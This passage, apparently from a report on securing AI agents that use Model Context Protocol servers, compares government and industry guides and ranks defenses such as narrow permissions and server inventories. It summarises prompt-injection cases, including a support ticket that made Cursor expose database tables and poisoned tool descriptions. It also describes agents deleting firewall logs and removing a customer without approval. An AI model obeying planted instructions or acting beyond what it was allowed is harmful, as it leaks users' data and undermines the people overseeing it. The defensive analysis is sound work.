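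The percentages should be read with caution because nobody tested the defenses for this study. A defense "covers" an attack if its design could reasonably detect, block or limit it. MCIP, for example, counts as covering prompt injection, but most successful attacks still worked against it in the tests described earlier. The groups of attacks are also small, so 50 percent of the network attacks is two attacks.

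Some of the paper's figures conflict with each other. Its summary lists ToolHive, a system for deploying servers, as covering all six registry attacks, but its detailed list marks tool poisoning, one of the six, as not covered. According to the text, only one defense covers any network attacks, but the summary lists three. The paper also describes the registry layer as both well protected and underdefended, which is less contradictory than it sounds because ten of the 13 defenses cover at most one registry attack.

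The broadest defense covers about 13 of the 49 attacks, according to the summary's figures, so buying one product would leave defenders exposed to most of them. The host is assigned the most attacks and has fairly weak coverage, although it is the only place where software can monitor every connected server and stop a call before it runs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening the host's permission checks and records first. That advice seems sound even if the figures are rough.

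### Where the guides disagree

On 20 May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, its guide to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NSA and four other cyber security agencies, covers agents in general. MCP's maintainers have their own guide, *Security Best Practices*. The three guides begin with different advice.

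| Guide | Where it starts | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, October 2025 | Creation of the server | Safeguards for deployment, operation and maintenance |
| Coalition for Secure AI, January 2026 | Identity of users and agents, narrow delegation | Approval, logs, inventory |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Low-risk tasks only, minimal permissions | Secure deployment and monitoring |
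| NSA, May 2026 | Maintained servers, separate zones for sensitive data | Logs, inventory, network scans |
| Official MCP guidance, August 2026 draft | Login flaws and misuse of tokens | Compromised local servers |

The order of each guide's advice partly reflects who it is written for. The official guidance is mainly for people who build logins and run servers, so it starts with their work. Hou and colleagues arrange safeguards by phase and threat, which shows when someone can act but not what is most urgent. The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI don't present their lists as rankings either.

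The guides also disagree on whether agents should handle sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the software company should not have connected its customer database. The other guides mostly explain how to make such connections safer.

Another disagreement is about where to run a server. The NSA prefers a local server for private data, because less information leaves the organization. The Coalition for Secure AI advises using a server hosted by the service's own provider, such as GitHub's server for GitHub. The Coalition's advice makes more sense for source code that a company keeps on GitHub, since GitHub already has the code and no other third party needs to receive it. For a database on the company's own machines, a local server avoids giving the data to anyone new.

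The Coalition also tells organizations to run servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot easily read. These environments can protect a server from a hostile cloud operator, but they don't fix flaws in the server's code or stop a model from misusing a valid permission. A small company can adopt them later.

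### Inventory and removal

An inventory should record each server's version, owner and purpose, as the Coalition recommends, along with its source, its credentials and the machines that run it. The company can then see within minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects it.

The NSA and the Coalition both recommend searching for servers that nobody approved, and the NSA suggests repeated network scans because servers may change ports. These scans would miss the company's email and database servers, because local servers that use STDIO open no network port. So the company also has to read each host's settings files, which is where the SANDWORM_MODE malware added its rogue server. Neither the NSA nor the Coalition gives a figure for how much an inventory reduces attacks.

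Removing a server takes away its tools, descriptions and future updates. It also makes a complete path for data theft less likely, as the earlier calculation with randomly chosen servers shows, though that calculation did not measure actual thefts. Removal fails if the company forgets to cancel the server's key, or if the coding application's built-in tools can do what the server did.

### Narrow permissions

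Narrow permissions work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, because the service behind the tool rejects the request. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration with the database service Supabase, in which instructions in a support ticket could make Cursor expose private tables. The server had direct access to the database. Using an account without access to those tables would have prevented the leak.

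The Coalition also recommends tools with one clear purpose, such as a prepared query instead of a tool that runs any SQL. Suppose the software company has 5,000 customers and, on average, two out of 200 planted issues succeed. With a general query tool, the first success could expose every account. If the agent can look up only three customers per session, the two successes expose at most six. Without the session limit, a hijacked agent could call a narrow tool 5,000 times to look up every customer.

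Narrower permissions have clear limits, and no source here measures their benefit in real companies. An agent that needs permission to send email can still send a harmful email. Some services offer only broad permissions, and an agent may find a password elsewhere that grants more access. Permissions can also go out of date during a task. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent relies on permission checks made when it started, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using functions that should require a new check.

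### Isolation and outbound limits

Process isolation limits the files, programs and network connections that a local server can reach. Researchers injected a command into bytebot that could have reached the user's own files if bytebot had not been running in a container.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on containers as a strong barrier. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape its container. The Coalition suggests stronger options such as Kata Containers, which give each container its own small virtual machine. A simpler mistake is to give the container access to the programmer's home folder, which puts the keys back within the server's reach. Isolation also does not protect against a poisoned tool description.

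A company can limit outbound traffic by routing it through a proxy that permits only certain addresses. The NSA recommends listing the specific web addresses and access methods to permit. The Model Context Protocol's official guidance recommends a similar proxy for clients that run on servers, because a rogue server can otherwise direct a client's login requests to internal machines. A list of permitted addresses would also stop malware from sending passwords directly to an attacker's site.

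A proxy that only limits which addresses a program can reach would not have stopped `postmark-mcp` or the first messages between OpenAI's agents, which went through permitted services. The proxy should therefore also limit what a program may do at each address, although encrypted traffic can make that hard to check.

### Gateways and logs

A gateway is a program between clients and servers that can record each call and allow or block it. A company with many agents can use one to enforce its rules in a single place and cut off a server for all of them at once. In the MCP-DPT summary, the product MCP-Gateway has the highest coverage for both the host and the network connection, but this rating is again a judgement about its design.

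The NSA describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. A gateway may hold many users' credentials and have access to all their traffic, which makes it a valuable target. It also has no effect on a local server that the host starts directly. With three servers and a few programmers, the company can enforce most of the same rules in the host and the services.

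Logs help people notice an attack and work out what happened, though they don't stop a call. The NSA wants a record of every tool call, including its exact parameters and the identities involved. The Coalition also wants the log to include the prompt that led to the call. Such a log may contain customers' data and passwords, so the company needs to remove secrets from it and restrict who can read it.

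Monitoring helped AISI's staff stop their agents quickly, while OpenAI's on-call staff received a warning but let the test continue. An alert therefore needs someone with the authority and time to act on it. The agent also should not be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent that deletes firewall logs because an insider adds that request to an ordinary patching job and the agent's permissions allow it.

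### Approval and fatigue

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfill its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A confirmation prompt beforehand would have given the user a chance to object.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept prompts without reading them after seeing too many. In its guide, the Coalition for Secure AI lists it as a threat but gives no figures for how often it occurs with MCP. The Coalition also suggests that organizations prevent ordinary users from disabling the host's confirmation prompt. This could make the fatigue worse if the prompt appears before every call.

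Asking a programmer to approve fewer calls can catch more attacks. Suppose an agent makes 60 calls a day, and only four of them send, delete or change anything. Suppose also that the programmer checks 20 percent of prompts carefully when asked about all 60 calls, but 90 percent when asked about only those four. If an attack needs one harmful read and one harmful send, prompting for every call gives the programmer two chances to catch it and a 36 percent likelihood of doing so. Prompting only for the send leaves one chance, but raises the likelihood to 90 percent. Under these assumptions, prompting less often is better as long as the programmer carefully checks more than 36 percent of the rarer prompts.

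The calculation assumes that a read causes no harm by itself, but the arguments of a read call to a rogue server can contain stolen data. The company should therefore treat any call to a server it does not trust as sending data out. It should also decide for itself which tools are consequential instead of relying on the server's labels.

A useful confirmation prompt comes from the host and shows the full recipient and content. The Coalition also suggests that servers ask users to confirm actions, which helps when the server is honest but the model has made a mistake. A rogue server would skip the question or word it misleadingly.

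### An order of work

The scores below are illustrative judgements for a small company, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A high score for ease means the attacks are easy, and a high score for access means they would give an attacker a lot of access. A high score for "low damage" means little harm is still possible if the control fails.

| Control | Real use | Ease | Access | Coverage | Low cost | Low damage | Total | Total with cost tripled | Total with real use tripled |
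|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Inventory and removal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Process isolation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Approval of consequential actions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Outbound limits | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 17 |
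| Gateway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Narrow permissions and removal rank highest under all three sets of weights, and the gateway ranks lowest. The order in between is less stable. Approval moves above isolation if cost counts triple, and outbound limits tie with approval if evidence of real use counts triple. Changing one score by one point could also tie isolation with approval. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to which defenses come first and last, but not to the order of the rest.

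It also doesn't account for controls that depend on others. The company cannot narrow the permissions of a server it doesn't know about, so a quick inventory has to come first, even though narrowing permissions has the highest score. Some measures, such as turning on a prompt that the host already offers, take so little effort that the company can do them out of order.

This order largely agrees with the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) short list, published on 24 July, which starts with minimal permissions, followed by human approval of high-impact actions and continuous monitoring. This order differs from the Coalition's guide mainly by putting the inventory first instead of last. Urgent fixes are an exception. If strangers can reach a server with a known flaw, the company should disconnect it before doing anything else.

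### The company with three servers

On the first day, the programmers can do most of the important work with settings they already have:

1. They collect the MCP settings from every machine and list the servers. Suppose they find the forgotten arithmetic server from the earlier example. They remove it, since a spreadsheet can add up invoices.
2. They disconnect the email server and cancel its key with the email provider. Nobody at the company knows its developer, and a person can send the replies for now.
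3. They give the database server a new account that can read only invoices and a few customer details, then cancel the old password.
4. They replace the code-hosting token with one that can read only the public issue tracker and the repository that contains the invoice code.
5. They turn on approval for the coding application's own commands and web requests, which could otherwise send data out without any server.

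The agent can still investigate the customer's invoice problem and draft a reply. A planted issue could make it read other customers' invoices, but none of the remaining servers can post or send them. The data could still leak through a command a programmer approves too quickly or a reply they send without reading.

The company would also disconnect the database if it followed the stricter advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. If it receives only a few complaints a day, it should disconnect the database until a safer tool is ready, because looking up an account by hand takes a few minutes.

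During the first month, the company can build that tool, which returns invoices for one customer and limits the number of customers per session. It can also look for an email server from its email provider. If there is none, it can review another server, pin the versions of that server and its dependencies, and allow mail only to the address on a customer's account. It can then run each local server in a sandbox that has no access to the home folder and connects only to the service the server needs. It can send logs to storage that the agent cannot write to.

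At the end of the month, the programmers test these controls with made-up data. In a private test issue, they put a harmless instruction telling the agent to send a fictional customer's invoice to an outside test address. If one control blocks the invoice from being sent, they switch that control off in the test and see whether another blocks it.

Later, the company can replace its remaining long-term keys with short-lived ones and review unused servers every few months. It can let the agent do more without approval once its logged work has proved reliable. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the six agencies' guide similarly recommends introducing agents in stages with limited autonomy. A gateway becomes worthwhile when the company has too many agents or servers to manage separately. More ambitious designs that separate untrusted data from actions can also wait until this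 stage, unless the company's host already offers one.

### Who should do what

Users can choose servers and limit permissions, but they cannot repair a service that someone else runs. For example, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management software company, mixed data between organizations in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 of them. Customers could have given the server less data, but only Asana could fix the flaw.

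The protocol's maintainers should write rules that software can check, such as one on which server a token is for, and keep the official SDKs safe by default. Registries should verify publishers and remove malicious entries quickly. They should also warn people who have already installed a malicious entry, because removing it from the registry does not remove it from their computers.

Host makers should enforce permissions, withhold changed tool descriptions until the user has seen them, and show approval prompts that people can understand. They also control installation. Delimarsky (2025) warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that a one-click installation link with crafted settings could make a client run an attacker's commands. The proposal, now final, requires the user's explicit consent before a client runs any command to install a local server.

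Server developers should check inputs and tokens, offer narrow tools and publish signed releases. Users still have to decide which data an agent may see and cancel access when it is no longer needed.

These duties overlap on purpose. As Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out, no single party controls the whole system, so each attack needs a fallback defense run by someone else. But overlap also lets each party say that another is responsible, as the makers of agent frameworks did when they rejected reports about poisoned descriptions. Naming one party as the first line of defense for each attack makes shifting responsibility harder.

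### Secure defaults or free choice?

Secure defaults matter because many developers and users never change the settings. The Coalition for Secure AI says that MCP servers commonly accept connections on every network interface, which can expose a program meant for one machine to a whole network. If the SDKs accepted only local connections until a developer chose otherwise, one change by a few maintainers could protect many servers. The NSA blames part of the problem on a flexible and underspecified protocol, which leaves each implementer to work out what is safe.

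The case for leaving choices to implementers is that MCP connects systems with very different security needs. A public weather server may need no login, while a hospital's records need several layers of protection. The protocol also cannot verify that a host actually asked the user, and according to its documentation, it cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Detailed requirements may lead developers to add prompts that meet the rules but tire users.

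Requirements can also turn out to be wrong. In January 2026, the Coalition recommended automatic client registration for cases where clients could not be registered in advance. Six months later, the maintainers deprecated that feature, which had played a part in several confused deputy attacks. If the protocol had required it, removing it would have been harder.

The Model Context Protocol's official guidance already requires some protections and only recommends others. It requires servers to reject tokens not meant for them, because no legitimate server needs to accept such tokens. It only recommends that clients block requests to internal addresses, because some organizations run their login services on internal networks. The maintainers could go further by making the SDKs block these addresses until a developer lists the ones the client needs. An organization with an internal login service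 would have to add one line to its settings, and everyone else would get the protection automatically.
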